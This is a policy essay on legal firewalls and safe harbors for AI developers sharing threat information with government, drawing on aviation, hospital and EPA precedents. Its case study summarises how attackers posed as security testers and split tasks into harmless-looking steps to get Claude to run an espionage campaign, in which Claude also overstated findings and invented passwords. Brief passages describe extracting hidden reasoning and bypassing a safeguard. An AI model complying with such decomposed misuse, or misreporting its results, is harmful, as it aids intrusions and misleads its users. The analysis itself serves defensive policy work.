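# Firewalls and Safe Harbors in Threat Sharing Between AI Companies and Government

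## What companies share about threats, and why they fear sharing it

In threat sharing, companies and government exchange information about attacks, weaknesses, misuse or incidents. For example, a bank tells a federal agency which internet addresses a gang of fraudsters used, and the agency warns other banks. Governments need this help because most intrusions take place on private companies' networks, as the Washington think tank CNAS notes in *America's AI Cyber Defense Gap Needs Congress to Act* (2026). But information that helps defenders may also help somebody fine, sue or prosecute the company that shared it, or that company's customers.

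The two main protections against this are firewalls and safe harbors. A firewall is a rule or an organizational separation that keeps shared information from people who investigate, regulate or prosecute. The term does not refer to the network device here. A safe harbor is a legal promise that a party meeting stated conditions will not face stated penalties or lawsuits. *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024) uses the term differently, for protecting outside researchers from AI companies.

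Firewalls and safe harbors are much older than the AI industry. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, are new to threat sharing, and they hold an unusual kind of information.

### What a developer can see

Most customers use a frontier model over the internet, so their requests pass through servers that the developer or a cloud partner runs. If the developer keeps logs, its investigators can read an attacker's instructions to the model and often see the targets and half-finished tools. A government agency usually learns of the same attack from the victim or through its own intelligence gathering.

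Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, banned 832 accounts for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes the company's most notable recent cases. In one, an operator whom Anthropic linked to Russian state espionage used AI agents to test malware against security products and rebuild it until the products no longer caught it. Anthropic found that the operator had planned or launched attacks on more than 20 organizations, including ministries, embassies and defense companies. Each organization would ordinarily see only the attack on itself.

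A developer also learns how its own safeguards fail. Claude normally returns a coded reference in place of its private reasoning so that rivals can't copy the reasoning. Anthropic found that the Chinese company Moonshot had saved these references, opened new sessions and got Claude to turn them back into full text. A developer that reports such a method to anyone also reveals a weakness in its own product.

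Moonshot wanted the text for distillation, or training one model on the answers of a stronger one. Distillation is an ordinary technique, but developers treat it as theft when a competitor does it covertly and on a large scale. Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July 2026 to operators affiliated with Alibaba. Officials were already worried by April 2026, when the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, released a memorandum on the subject, according to the Washington Examiner article *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026).

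AI companies also find weaknesses in other people's software. In June 2026 Chris Meserole, head of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, told a House subcommittee that AI agents can now find previously unknown flaws by themselves. *Written Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026) gives the example of Google's Big Sleep agent, which had found roughly 20 such flaws in widely used open-source programs by August 2025. If a developer knows of a flaw like this, a leak would let attackers exploit it before the software's owner can repair it.

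Anthropic sees only what people do with Claude, and no developer can watch a model that somebody runs on private hardware. In one of the 2026 cases, a criminal used a stolen access key for about three weeks. Requests made with a stolen key at first look like the customer's own. Sometimes the first clue comes from another company. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes how a lead from WhatsApp began an investigation into a Cambodian fraud ring.

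### Who in government wants it

Several government bodies could use this material for different purposes. The National Security Agency (NSA) gathers foreign intelligence from communications and protects military and intelligence networks. Its analysts could compare an attacker's servers and habits with what they already know about a foreign intelligence service. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, helps civilian agencies and the operators of power grids, hospitals and other infrastructure defend their networks. Its staff want technical details quickly so they can warn the next target. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the Department of Commerce, tests models under voluntary agreements with developers and would care most about which safeguard failed and how.

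The FBI investigates computer crime and foreign spying inside the United States and takes its cases to federal prosecutors. Its agents want names, payment records and logs they can use as evidence in court. Regulators and state attorneys general focus more on the company than on the attacker. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) acts against firms that deceive consumers or treat them unfairly, and the Securities and Exchange Commission acts against those that mislead investors. State attorneys general enforce their own states' consumer and privacy laws.

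Some agencies hold more than one of these roles. The FBI does both intelligence and police work. The Department of Commerce houses CAISI and also the bureau that administers export controls, which carry criminal penalties. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposed that developers report dangerous capabilities, incidents and near misses to government. It suggested that specialist agencies might each receive the reports in their own field, but its list of relevant US bodies included both the government's AI testing institute and agencies that can punish companies, such as the export-control bureau and the FTC.

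### The espionage campaign of September 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected an espionage operation that it attributed, with high confidence, to a Chinese state-sponsored group. It published the details on November 13 in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). The rest of the argument uses this case as its example.

The attackers chose about 30 targets, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. They built a system around Claude Code, a tool that lets Claude write and run software, and told Claude they worked for a legitimate security firm and were testing defenses. The system split each attack into small tasks that looked harmless on their own. Claude scanned a target's network, found a flaw and wrote code to exploit it. After a human operator reviewed the result and approved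 the break-in, Claude collected passwords, moved through the network and sorted the stolen data by intelligence value. In one sequence Anthropic described, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human for two to ten minutes.

Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work overall. Humans stepped in at perhaps four to six decision points per campaign, according to Anthropic's shorter public summary. A handful of the break-ins succeeded. Claude overstated its findings and sometimes made up passwords, so the operators had to check everything.

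Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests for such dangers, told a House hearing that the company detected the campaign within two weeks of the first confirmed offensive activity (House Committee on Homeland Security, *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape*, 2026). An automated alarm set off a human investigation. Over the next ten days, Anthropic banned accounts, notified affected organizations and coordinated with authorities. It also shared technical traces with partners, including other AI developers with whom it has agreements.

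Thirteen days after publication, the House Committee on Homeland Security (2025) asked Anthropic's chief executive to testify. Anthropic had referred only to "relevant authorities", and Senators Hassan and Ernst (2025) asked the National Cyber Director when the company had told the government and which agencies had responded. At the hearing, Representative Seth Magaziner asked Graham why detection "took so long". Another member asked which part of Homeland Security to thank for working with the company, and Graham could not name one. This is weak evidence that a channel was missing, since Graham runs a research team and described the company's work with CAISI in some detail. The members were mostly grateful, and the public response consisted of letters and a hearing. A company deciding whether to make a confidential report learns little from this about how an enforcer would treat it.

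The rest of the example is hypothetical. Suppose a developer in Anthropic's position reviews its logs before reporting to the government and finds that the same group had been attacking targets for six weeks before anyone at the company noticed. Anthropic has reported no such lapse. The developer's lawyers would like to leave out the earlier date more than any other fact, but it is about the most useful fact in the file for the victims, who can use it to decide how far back to search their own systems.

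### What the report could cost the developer

If the developer had told customers that it catches misuse promptly, the FTC or a state attorney general could cite the six weeks as evidence that the claim was deceptive. Organizations that lost data could sue for negligence and use the log review to argue that earlier action would have kept the intruders out. Investors could also sue if the company had told them that its monitoring worked.

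Privacy claims would come from people whose data is in the logs, some of whom may never have dealt with the developer. In the distillation cases of 2026, Anthropic found that Moonshot, DeepSeek and Xiaomi had fed Claude their own users' conversations, which contained names, email addresses and company data. A developer that sends raw logs to an agency may disclose private information about people like these as well as about the attacker.

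Sharing with rivals raises antitrust risk, because a plaintiff could present the exchange as a way for competitors to agree on which customers to refuse. Meserole told Congress that companies need clear guidance on what security information they may share under antitrust and export-control law. He also asked for clear guidance on when the public could obtain information that companies volunteer to agencies. Anyone may request a federal agency's records under the Freedom of Information Act. The act exempts confidential business information, but the agency, and in the end a judge, decides whether the exemption applies.

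If the developer's lawyers ran the log review to give legal advice or prepare for a lawsuit, it would normally be privileged, meaning the company could refuse to show it to an opponent in court. But most federal appeals courts hold that a company that gives a privileged document to one agency can no longer withhold it from private plaintiffs.

The developer's customers also have reason to fear threat reports. The spies of September 2025 posed as security testers, and real testers send similar requests. A report that includes a tester's account could lead federal agents to investigate someone who did nothing wrong, and customers who expect that will take their work elsewhere.

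So far, the episode that best shows how realistic these fears are for AI developers involved a weakness in a safeguard. In June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to stop exporting its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if it disobeyed, according to Freifeld and Shepardson's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. Officials believed users could get around a safeguard meant to keep Fable 5 from finding software flaws. Anthropic replied that the workaround had exposed only minor flaws, which other public models could also find. The department lifted the controls on June 30, after Anthropic added new safeguards.

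Anthropic had not reported itself, though. The Trump adviser David Sacks said that a trusted partner of both sides had reported the weakness and that Anthropic had refused to fix it, according to Tom's Hardware. So the episode is not an example of an agency punishing a company for reporting its own weakness, and a promise to spare companies that report themselves would not have applied. But it shows that a report of a failed safeguard can lead to a legal order within days, which a developer with a similar weakness to report would surely remember.

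Fear of disclosure can also discourage companies from looking for problems in the first place. Kolt and colleagues listed legal liability, reputation and trade secrets among developers' reasons for staying silent, and added that a duty to disclose test results might deter some from testing rigorously. The hypothetical developer could similarly decline to review its old logs. CNAS gives an older example of silence, from May 2000, when an information-sharing body for the financial industry knew of the ILOVEYOU virus hours before the government did but did not directly alert the agencies concerned. The virus went on to reach an estimated tenth of the world's internet-connected devices. CNAS blames the legal risks of the time. That may be right, but poor habits or missing contact details would explain the events equally well.

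### How a protection works

A firewall and a safe harbor address different fears, and either can exist alone. With only a firewall, CAISI might receive the developer's report under a rule that forbids passing it to the FTC. If a victim complains to the FTC, the commission can still investigate, find the six weeks in the logs and seek the full penalty. With only a safe harbor, the developer might send the report to every agency in Washington under a law that waives fines for companies that come forward within 30 days. The FTC could then read everything but could not fine the company for it. How the law treats private plaintiffs and the developer's customers would depend on its wording.

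Kolt and colleagues proposed safe harbors from liability for developers that take part in a reporting scheme, modeled on environmental and financial regulation. They also suggested that a developer might tell some government bodies about a dangerous capability and not others. That would be only part of a firewall, because the recipients could still pass the report on.

Real schemes combine firewalls and safe harbors, and a scheme's label is a poor guide to what it does. It helps to examine each part of a protection separately.

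| Part | The question it settles | In the hypothetical case |
|---|---|---|
| Receiving body | Which organization gets the report first, and who may see it afterwards? | CAISI gets the log review. May the FBI ask for a copy? |
| Permitted uses | What may a recipient do with it? A list of these is a use restriction. | Staff may warn victims. May they also open a case against the developer? |
| Derivative use | May enforcers treat the report as a lead to other evidence, and use that against the reporter? | A regulator reads about the six weeks, then demands the original logs. |
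| Independent discovery | What if an enforcer gets the same facts by its own powers, without the report? | A victim complains, and a state attorney general demands the logs. |
| Immunity from suit | Which lawsuits does the law bar? | Users cannot sue over the sharing of their data. Can victims sue over the missed attack? |
| Secrecy | Can the public, or an opponent in court, obtain the report? | A journalist files a public-records request. |
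| Conditions | What must the reporter do to qualify? | The developer must report on time and fix its alarms. |
| Exceptions | When does the protection fall away? | The developer knew of the attack and hid it. |

Derivative use and independent discovery cause the most trouble because they look alike from outside. In both, a regulator obtains the developer's own logs through a lawful demand. They differ in what prompted the demand, and the regulator's staff may be the only people who know that, so it matters a great deal who has to prove it. In *Kastigar v. United States* (1972), the US Supreme Court held that when prosecutors force a witness to testify under immunity and later charge that witness, they must prove that their evidence came from a source wholly independent of the testimony. A company that volunteers a report has no such protection unless a statute or an agreement provides it.

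A law can grant immunity from suits over the act of sharing but still allow suits over the conduct that the shared report reveals. CNAS describes the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (CISA 2015, as distinct from CISA the agency) as protecting companies from lawsuits that arise from the sharing itself. That would help the hypothetical developer if users sued because it gave their data to the government, but not if victims sued because its monitoring failed to raise an alarm.

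Conditions usually amount to a test of good faith. A good-faith report is one that a company makes honestly, promptly and for a protective purpose, but each scheme defines these terms for itself, and small differences in the definitions determine who qualifies. For example, if a scheme measures promptness from the start of the misuse, the developer was already more than a month late when it discovered the misuse. If the scheme measures from when somebody at the company notices, the developer can still qualify, but so can a company that deliberately avoided looking for misuse.

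## Aviation and hospital reports sent to a body that cannot punish

On December 1, 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control while descending through cloud toward Dulles Airport, outside Washington. They went down to 1,800 feet too early and hit a mountaintop in Virginia, killing everyone on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. They discovered the error after landing and reported it to United's new internal program, and United warned its own pilots. NASA's *The Case for Confidential Incident Reporting Systems* recounts that no method existed for passing the warning to other airlines.

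The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US civil aviation regulator, started a national reporting program in May 1975. The agency offered to waive discipline for people who promptly reported an incident, unless it involved a crime, an accident, recklessness, willful misconduct or gross negligence. It also promised not to use the information against whoever supplied it. Pilots were still wary because the FAA itself read the reports. William Reynard explains in *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data* that people hesitate to describe their own errors to an authority that can discipline or fine them.

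So the FAA asked NASA, a research agency with no power over pilot certificates, to receive the reports, remove the names and analyze what was left. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened on April 15, 1976. The FAA pays for most of it but cannot read the raw reports. Charles Billings, one of the system's founders, counted 1,464 reports in the first quarter. Reynard, who later directed the system, gives no count for the FAA's own program, so his history cannot show how many reports the switch to NASA added.

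### What happens to a report

Suppose an airline captain climbs 600 feet above the assigned altitude because both pilots are busy with a checklist. The captain reports the error to NASA on a form, almost certainly online, since NASA receives over 99 percent of reports electronically. The form has a space to describe what happened and an identification strip for the captain's name and contact details.

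Two analysts read the report within five working days, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. They look first for crimes and accidents. NASA sends reports of crimes to the Justice Department and the FAA, and reports of accidents to the National Transportation Safety Board and the FAA. It leaves the names on these reports and tells the reporter that it has sent them. The captain's mistake is neither a crime nor an accident, so the report stays with NASA.

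An analyst may phone the captain to ask what the checklist was and who was watching the altimeter. The call has to come early, because NASA then returns the strip to the captain as a receipt and keeps no copy. Staff also replace the names of people and companies, and the aircraft's number, with substitutes. Analysts combine reports of the same event, classify the causes and put the more informative cases in a public database. Finally, NASA destroys the original, on paper and on its computers, so that it could not identify the captain even if a court ordered it to.

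When a report describes a hazard that is still there, such as a misleading chart or a broken beacon, NASA sends an alert, without names, to whoever can fix it. After one such alert in 2023, Los Angeles International Airport promised to enlarge a painted X that pilots could miss in bad weather and to move it closer to the runway edge. NASA can't order a repair. In the system's first three months, it sent 130 alerts and received 108 replies, and in 70 of those cases somebody was taking action.

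### Two protections for one mistake

The captain has a firewall and a safe harbor, and they cover different situations.

The firewall is a 1979 federal regulation, 14 CFR 91.25. It bars the FAA from using an ASRS report, "or information derived therefrom", in any enforcement action, with exceptions for accidents and crimes. The quoted words cover derivative use, so an FAA inspector may not use the report as a lead to the captain's training records and build a case on those. NASA has also agreed not to release anything that would identify a reporter, and the FAA has agreed not to ask for it. The FAA states in its circular *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) that confidentiality has never failed under NASA's management.

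FAA inspectors never see the report, so they seldom have to prove where their evidence came from, as prosecutors must under *Kastigar*. The separation of the two agencies and the destruction of the originals largely replace the court hearing that would otherwise be needed.

None of this helps if an air traffic controller saw the captain's altitude on radar and told the FAA. That is independent discovery, and the FAA will act on it. Here the safe harbor matters. In the circular, the FAA treats a report to NASA as a sign of a "constructive attitude". It may still record a finding that the captain broke a rule, but it will impose neither a civil penalty nor a suspension of the captain's certificate if four conditions hold:

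1. The violation was inadvertent and not deliberate.
2. It did not involve a criminal offense, an accident, or an action under 49 U.S.C. § 44709 that reveals a lack of qualification or competency.
3. The FAA has not found, in any earlier enforcement action, that the person violated the aviation statute or its regulations in the five years before the incident.
4. The person proves that they completed a written report and delivered or mailed it to NASA within 10 days after the violation, or after the date when they became aware or should have been aware of it.

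The returned strip is the captain's proof of meeting the last condition. A pilot can file any number of reports without using up the waiver, but a finding of violation uses it up for five years, because another violation in that time would fail the third condition. The safe harbor also has a weaker legal basis than the firewall. The FAA notes that its circular lacks the force of law.

In the older version that Reynard quotes, the 10 days ran only from the violation. The newer wording helps people who learn of a mistake late, but because it includes "should have been aware", people who deliberately avoided looking do not benefit. Under this wording, the hypothetical developer would have 10 days from its log review unless the enforcer could show that competent staff would have noticed the attacks sooner, which would presumably be the main point of legal dispute.

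Reynard calls the firewall "use immunity" and the waiver "transactional immunity". The aviation community had not specifically asked for the waiver, and the FAA narrowed it in July 1979 after a dispute about whether it should exist. Reynard reports general agreement that the broader version would eventually have ended both the waiver and the program. He also thought that a reporting system might conceivably succeed without a waiver but never without a firewall. He was well placed to judge, but ASRS has always had some kind of waiver, so nobody has tested whether it could succeed without one.

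### What fifty years of reports can show

Narrowing the waiver evidently did not deter people from reporting. NASA received about 400 reports a month in the early days. Reynard counted more than 297,000 in roughly the first nineteen years, an average of about 1,300 a month. NASA received 106,087 reports in 2023. By April 2026 the total had passed 2.3 million, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

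It is harder to say how much of the growth the protections caused. Many airlines run internal reporting programs, under which the FAA gives pilots a separate limited immunity, and most of these programs send copies of the reports to NASA. A report can therefore count toward the NASA total even if the pilot filed it mainly for the airline's program. The total also depends on the amount of flying. It fell from 107,879 reports in 2019 to 65,656 in 2020, the first year of the pandemic.

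The effect on safety is even harder to measure because, as Reynard put it, nobody can document a non-event. NASA credits the system with "considerable" input into the sterile cockpit rule of 1981, which bars crews from nonessential tasks during critical stages of a flight, and with a part in the origins of collision-avoidance equipment. NASA is describing its own program, so the contents of the reports are perhaps better evidence. More than 70 percent of the reports Reynard counted involved human error, and most reporters admitted their own mistakes frankly. Accident investigators rarely get such testimony, since the crew may be dead or afraid of a lawsuit.

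The reports are a poor basis for statistics. NASA warns that they are not a representative sample of what happens in the air, and its *ASRS Database Online* adds that the agency does not verify them. Its analysts may not even call a second witness. If reports of near misses on runways doubled, pilots might be having twice as many or might just have become more willing to admit them. But a warning about a bad chart needs only one accurate report. Threat sharing is similar. A bank can block an attacker's servers without knowing how common such attacks are, but a minister would learn little from voluntary reports about whether attacks are rising.

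### The hospital privilege and the state courts

American hospitals had a problem similar to the pilots', but with malpractice lawyers instead of FAA inspectors. In 1999 the Institute of Medicine estimated that preventable errors killed between 44,000 and 98,000 hospital patients a year. Congress responded with the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005. Under the act, a hospital collects reports of errors in an internal "patient safety evaluation system" and sends them to a patient safety organization. This outside body, certified by the Department of Health and Human Services, studies errors across many hospitals and sends back advice, but it cannot punish anyone.

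NASA relies on anonymity, but the act gives reports a legal privilege, which bars courts, regulators and licensing boards from demanding "patient safety work product". That term covers material that a hospital assembles for a patient safety organization and reports to it, along with the analysis done inside the system. Someone who leaks identifiable material can face a fine. A criminal court can obtain work product only after a judge has examined it privately and found that it contains evidence of a crime, is material to the case and is not reasonably available elsewhere. This exception is much narrower than the one in ASRS, where NASA hands over every report of a crime.

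The act has no safe harbor, so a hospital that reports a fatal mistake can still lose a lawsuit over it if the family proves the case with other evidence. The privilege does not cover medical records, other original records, or any information that the hospital collects or keeps separately from the protected system. Most of the litigation has been about that last category.

Luvetta Goff died after complications in an elective spine operation at the University of Kentucky Hospital in January 2011. A surgical nurse filed a report the same day, and Goff's estate, which was suing three surgeons, asked for it. Kentucky regulations required hospitals to keep incident reports, but this hospital created all of them in its patient safety organization's protected web system, so no copy existed elsewhere. In *Tibbs v. Bunnell*, Justice Scott (2014) concluded that information state law requires a hospital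 to keep cannot become privileged just because the hospital stored it only in a protected database, and that a trial judge should review the report privately and release whatever an ordinary incident report would have contained.

Two of the six participating justices dissented. They agreed that the estate was entitled to the state-required information, but thought it should come from the hospital's ordinary records. They warned that hospitals would be less willing to take part if judges could sift through the protected files. In a brief to the US Supreme Court, Univ. HealthSystem Safety Intelligence PSO and AMA (2015) argued that the decision undermined efforts to reduce patient deaths. They had an interest in a strong privilege, and they were predicting the decision's effects, not counting lost reports.

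Only three justices fully supported Scott's opinion, so it did not bind later courts. Two years later, in *Baptist Health Richmond v. Clouse* (2016), the Kentucky Supreme Court acknowledged that the opinion was not binding but adopted nearly the same rule. Under *Clouse*, a hospital may keep everything in one protected system, but whatever it needs from that system to meet state requirements is not privileged.

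Florida's highest court went further. In 2004, more than 80 percent of the state's voters approved Amendment 7, which gives patients access to records of "any adverse medical incident", including incidents that harmed other patients. Jean Charles sued a Jacksonville hospital over his sister Marie's severe neurological injury and asked for such records. The hospital handed over the reports it had to make to the state and two internal reports about Marie, but withheld other internal reports as privileged. In *Charles v. Southern Baptist Hospital of Florida*, Justice Pariente (2017) held that the withheld reports were not privileged, because Florida law required hospitals to create and keep them, and that the federal act did not override patients' constitutional right to see them.

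The hospitals had a reasonable complaint. In 2008 the Department of Health and Human Services had told them that, to avoid the cost of running two systems, they could collect everything in one protected system and later take out what a state required. But in the same rulemaking it had said that information collected to meet outside obligations was not protected. Pariente answered that if the hospital won, any provider could decide what patients would see in court by choosing where to file it. That argument seems right for records that the law already required, but less convincing for the candid analysis that staff write only because of the privilege.

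Later decisions have protected some of that analysis. Jackson Kelly's *Kentucky Supreme Court Peer Review Privilege Decision re Hospital Root Cause Analysis* explains that in a 2025 case, Kentucky's court fully protected a hospital's root cause analysis, a study of why an error happened. The protection covers even the facts in the analysis, including those the patient cannot get elsewhere. The court did not protect the incident report that the same hospital prepared to satisfy the state. In Florida, an appeals court upheld the privilege for a safety event report in 2022, according to the law firm Post & Schell, which hoped the case would lead the state's highest court to reconsider *Charles*.

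A privilege like this would protect only some of the hypothetical developer's records. Its server logs are original records, so the victims' lawyers could demand them. An internal study of why the alarms did not go off for six weeks looks more like a root cause analysis, and a court might well protect it. But the lawyers could still find the date of the first attack in the logs. If a state also required developers to keep records of safety incidents, a court that followed Kentucky or Florida would treat those records as unprotected too. Each new reporting requirement therefore narrows a privilege for voluntary reports, unless the legislature says otherwise.

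### Thousands of pilots, a handful of developers

Airline and air-taxi pilots sent NASA 4,695 reports in February 2026. Without a name, an airline or an aircraft number, one captain's report of a missed altitude looks much like other captains' reports of the same error.

Frontier developers are harder to anonymize because there are so few of them. If only six companies could have sent a report, an enforcer who knows nothing else about it has a one-in-six chance of guessing the sender, and every detail improves the odds. If the words Anthropic and Claude were deleted from the report on the espionage campaign of September 2025, it would still describe a Chinese state-sponsored group, about 30 targets, and a coding tool that the attackers had turned into a hacking system. An FTC lawyer who follows the industry could probably name the company, and a call to one of the victims would confirm it.

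NASA's analysts could delete every clue to the developer's identity, but other developers need to know how the attackers got past the safeguard, which depends on the product, and victims need the dates. The people handling the report would also need to reach the developer again. For example, an intelligence analyst who matched the attacker's servers to another campaign two months later would have questions, and under NASA's procedure nobody would know whom to ask. There are enough individual engineers for them to stay anonymous if they report on their own behalf, but their employer would be just as easy to recognize.

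The exclusion for crimes would cause even more trouble, because it covers crimes by anyone, not just the person reporting, and almost every report about misuse of a model describes a crime. A scheme that copied the ASRS rules word for word would have sent the September 2025 report to federal prosecutors with the developer's name on it. The drafters of an AI scheme would have to separate the attacker's offense from any offense by the developer. They would also have to decide how to treat successful break-ins, which are the closest thing in this field to accidents, because accidents lose all protection under ASRS.

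The independent receiving body carries over better. NASA argues that companies that keep their own incident files may be tempted to suppress reports that would embarrass them or help a rival, and that other companies never hear of the rest. An AI developer that discovers a new method of attack and warns only its own staff would be repeating what United did in the autumn of 1974. But the receiving body has to be truly independent of the officials who can punish. NASA and the FAA have different heads and missions. CAISI, the government's AI testing center, cannot fine a developer, but it is part of the Department of Commerce, whose secretary threatened Anthropic with criminal penalties in June 2026.

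Aviation regulators rely much less on anonymity when they deal with airlines, which are also few and easy to recognize. Airlines can record data from routine flights under FAA-approved programs, and a Department of Transportation rule bars the FAA from using the data against the airline or its employees, except over criminal or deliberate acts. In return, the airlines give the FAA aggregate data on safety trends. This arrangement restricts how the data can be used instead of hiding who reported it, and is probably a better model for AI developers than the NASA form.

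In October 2026 an FAA order added a promise of secrecy for organizations that share information through the US Aviation Safety Team, a partnership of government and industry. According to *FAA Shields Voluntary Safety Reports* (Ryan, 2026), the order generally exempts their safety reports and risk assessments from public-records requests, indefinitely if necessary. It does not cover possible crimes, intentional falsification, reckless conduct or substance abuse. The order protects the information from journalists and competitors, but itself contains no promise about enforcement. Companies that want leniency for their own violations can use a separate program, described in the FAA's *Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program* (2024). They report directly to the enforcer, as they do under the Environmental Protection Agency's penalty waiver.

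## The EPA's penalty waiver for companies that report themselves

Under its Audit Policy, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) forgives part of the penalty when a company reports its own violations. The policy has no firewall, so EPA reads the report and knows which company sent it.

The policy came out of a dispute in the early 1990s. Pollution law often forces companies to look for their own violations. *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2004) reports that Occidental Petroleum had to monitor 140,000 points for possible leaks to comply at its Texas plants. Some companies reported violations that nobody else might have noticed, and then received large fines for them. The best-known case involved Coors in Colorado. Industry asked for protection, and 26 states had responded by August 2001 with laws that kept audit documents out of court, gave immunity to companies that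 reported, or did both. EPA called such laws "secrecy and amnesty" and threatened to take regulatory powers back from states that adopted them. Its own, narrower offer was the Audit Policy, formally titled *Incentives for Self-Policing* (1995). A revision that took effect in May 2000 extended the disclosure deadline to 21 days.

### What EPA forgives and what it keeps

A civil penalty under the environmental laws generally has two parts. The gravity part reflects how serious the violation was. The economic benefit part takes back what the company gained by breaking the law, such as the price of a filter it never bought. EPA waives the whole gravity part if the company meets nine conditions:

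1. It found the violation through an environmental audit or a compliance management system.
2. It did not find the violation through monitoring, sampling or auditing that the law already required.
3. It told EPA in writing within 21 days of discovery, or sooner if another law says so.
4. It found and disclosed the violation before a regulator would probably have identified it through an investigation or a tip.
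5. It corrected the violation and repaired the damage, in most cases within 60 days of discovery.
6. It took steps to prevent a recurrence.
7. The same or a closely related violation had not occurred at the same facility in the past three years, or as part of a pattern across the company's facilities in the past five.
8. The violation caused no serious actual harm, presented no imminent and substantial danger, and did not breach an order or consent agreement.
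9. It cooperated with EPA.

A company that fails only the first condition gets 75 percent off the gravity penalty. EPA may collect the economic benefit the company gained from the violation in either case. The telephone company GTE disclosed that it had not notified authorities about batteries containing sulfuric acid at 229 sites. EPA excused $2.38 million in gravity penalties, and GTE paid $52,264 for the economic benefit.

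EPA also promises not to recommend criminal prosecution of a company that discloses a crime and meets the applicable conditions. The company need not have found the crime through a systematic audit, but it must act in good faith and adopt a systematic way of preventing another. Justice Department prosecutors still decide for themselves whether to bring charges. The policy is guidance for EPA's staff, so a company cannot enforce it in court. It is legally as weak as the FAA's waiver for pilots, and it does not prevent private lawsuits.

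Since 1986, the EPA has promised not to routinely request companies' audit reports to start investigations. This is the closest thing to a use restriction, and it does not protect reports that companies volunteer.

The hypothetical AI developer that missed six weeks of attacks would struggle to qualify under rules like these. EPA starts the 21 days as soon as the facts would lead a reasonable person in any employee's or agent's position to think that the company may have broken the law. One engineer's unanswered message about odd traffic could start that period long before the log review. If the attackers did serious damage, the eighth condition would rule out the waiver. And if a law required developers to monitor for misuse, anything they found through that monitoring would fail the second condition.

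EPA still offered these terms in 2026. Companies now submit most civil disclosures through the online eDisclosure system, which processes routine ones automatically. *Environmental Auditing and Penalty Mitigation under the Trump Administration* (D'Angelo and Green, 2025) describes an agency that relies more on cooperation and less on adversarial enforcement. Butler Snow's *EPA's Compliance First Orientation Offers Opportunity for Regulated Entities* advises Tennessee companies to disclose while this approach lasts. Both are law firms' advice to potential clients, but they are probably right that EPA has become more cooperative. It is less clear whether this will lead to more reports, because companies that worry less about getting caught have less reason to report themselves.

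### When reporting pays

*Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) gives the standard economic argument for such schemes. When violators report themselves, the government saves the cost of detecting them. The violators also bear less risk, because they face a certain penalty instead of an uncertain one.

An agency can reduce penalties for companies that report themselves without weakening deterrence. Suppose the full penalty is $10 million and a company that stays silent has a 10 percent chance of being caught. Staying silent then costs the company $1 million on average. If the agency charges companies that report slightly less than $1 million, reporting is cheaper than staying silent, but breaking the law still costs about $1 million.

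But the penalty is seldom the only cost of reporting. A company that cares only about money will report when:

*penalty after reporting + other costs of reporting < chance of detection × full penalty*

Suppose the hypothetical developer faces the same $10 million penalty and 10 percent chance of detection, but its report would lead to $1.5 million in private suits. Even if the agency waives the entire penalty, reporting costs $1.5 million. Staying silent costs $1 million on average, or $1.15 million if detection would bring the same suits, so the developer does better by not reporting.

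| Change to the example | Cost of reporting | Average cost of silence | Does reporting pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None: the agency waives the whole penalty | $1.5 million | $1 million | No |
| The chance of detection rises to 20 percent | $1.5 million | $2 million | Yes |
| The full penalty doubles to $20 million | $1.5 million | $2 million | Yes |
| A law halves the cost of private suits | $0.75 million | $1 million | Yes |
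| The same law applies, but the agency keeps $0.5 million of the penalty | $1.25 million | $1 million | No |

Once the agency has waived everything, it has no more leniency to offer, but it can inspect more often or seek higher penalties against companies that hide violations. Protection from private suits usually has to come from a legislature. A firewall can also help if it keeps the report from other enforcers, and secrecy can help by keeping it from plaintiffs. A company that fears a $10 million loss might also pay more than $1 million to remove the risk, which is Kaplow and Shavell's second advantage.

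Their model assumes that companies already know about their violations. As Pfaff and Sanchirico point out, finding violations is often the expensive part. It can also be risky, because an audit creates documents that an opponent can demand, and employees who learn of the violations can talk. If a log review raised the developer's chance of detection from 10 to 30 percent, the expected penalty would rise from $1 million to $3 million, so the developer would save $2 million in expected penalties by skipping the review.

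In earlier work, Pfaff and Sanchirico proposed that regulators reduce the fine whenever a company's own audit helped them detect a violation, even if the company had not disclosed it. In this example, a fine of about $3.3 million would bring the expected penalty back to $1 million. That could work well for pollution, because a company that quietly fixes a leak has still protected the river. It works less well for threat sharing. A developer that quietly bans the attackers and repairs its alarms has not warned the victims, and the attackers may still be inside their networks.

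### What companies chose to report

EPA's split between gravity and economic benefit affects which violations companies report. Pfaff and Sanchirico show how with a short formula. Let *F* be the full penalty, *x* the share of it that reflects gravity, and *p* the chance of detection. A company that reports pays only the economic benefit, *F*(1 − *x*), while a company that stays silent pays *pF* on average. Reporting is therefore cheaper when *x* > 1 − *p*, whatever the size of the penalty. Gravity made up 98 percent of GTE's penalty, so reporting was cheaper if the chance of detection exceeded 2 percent. If a factory's savings on pollution equipment made up 40 percent of its penalty, the chance would have to exceed 40 percent.

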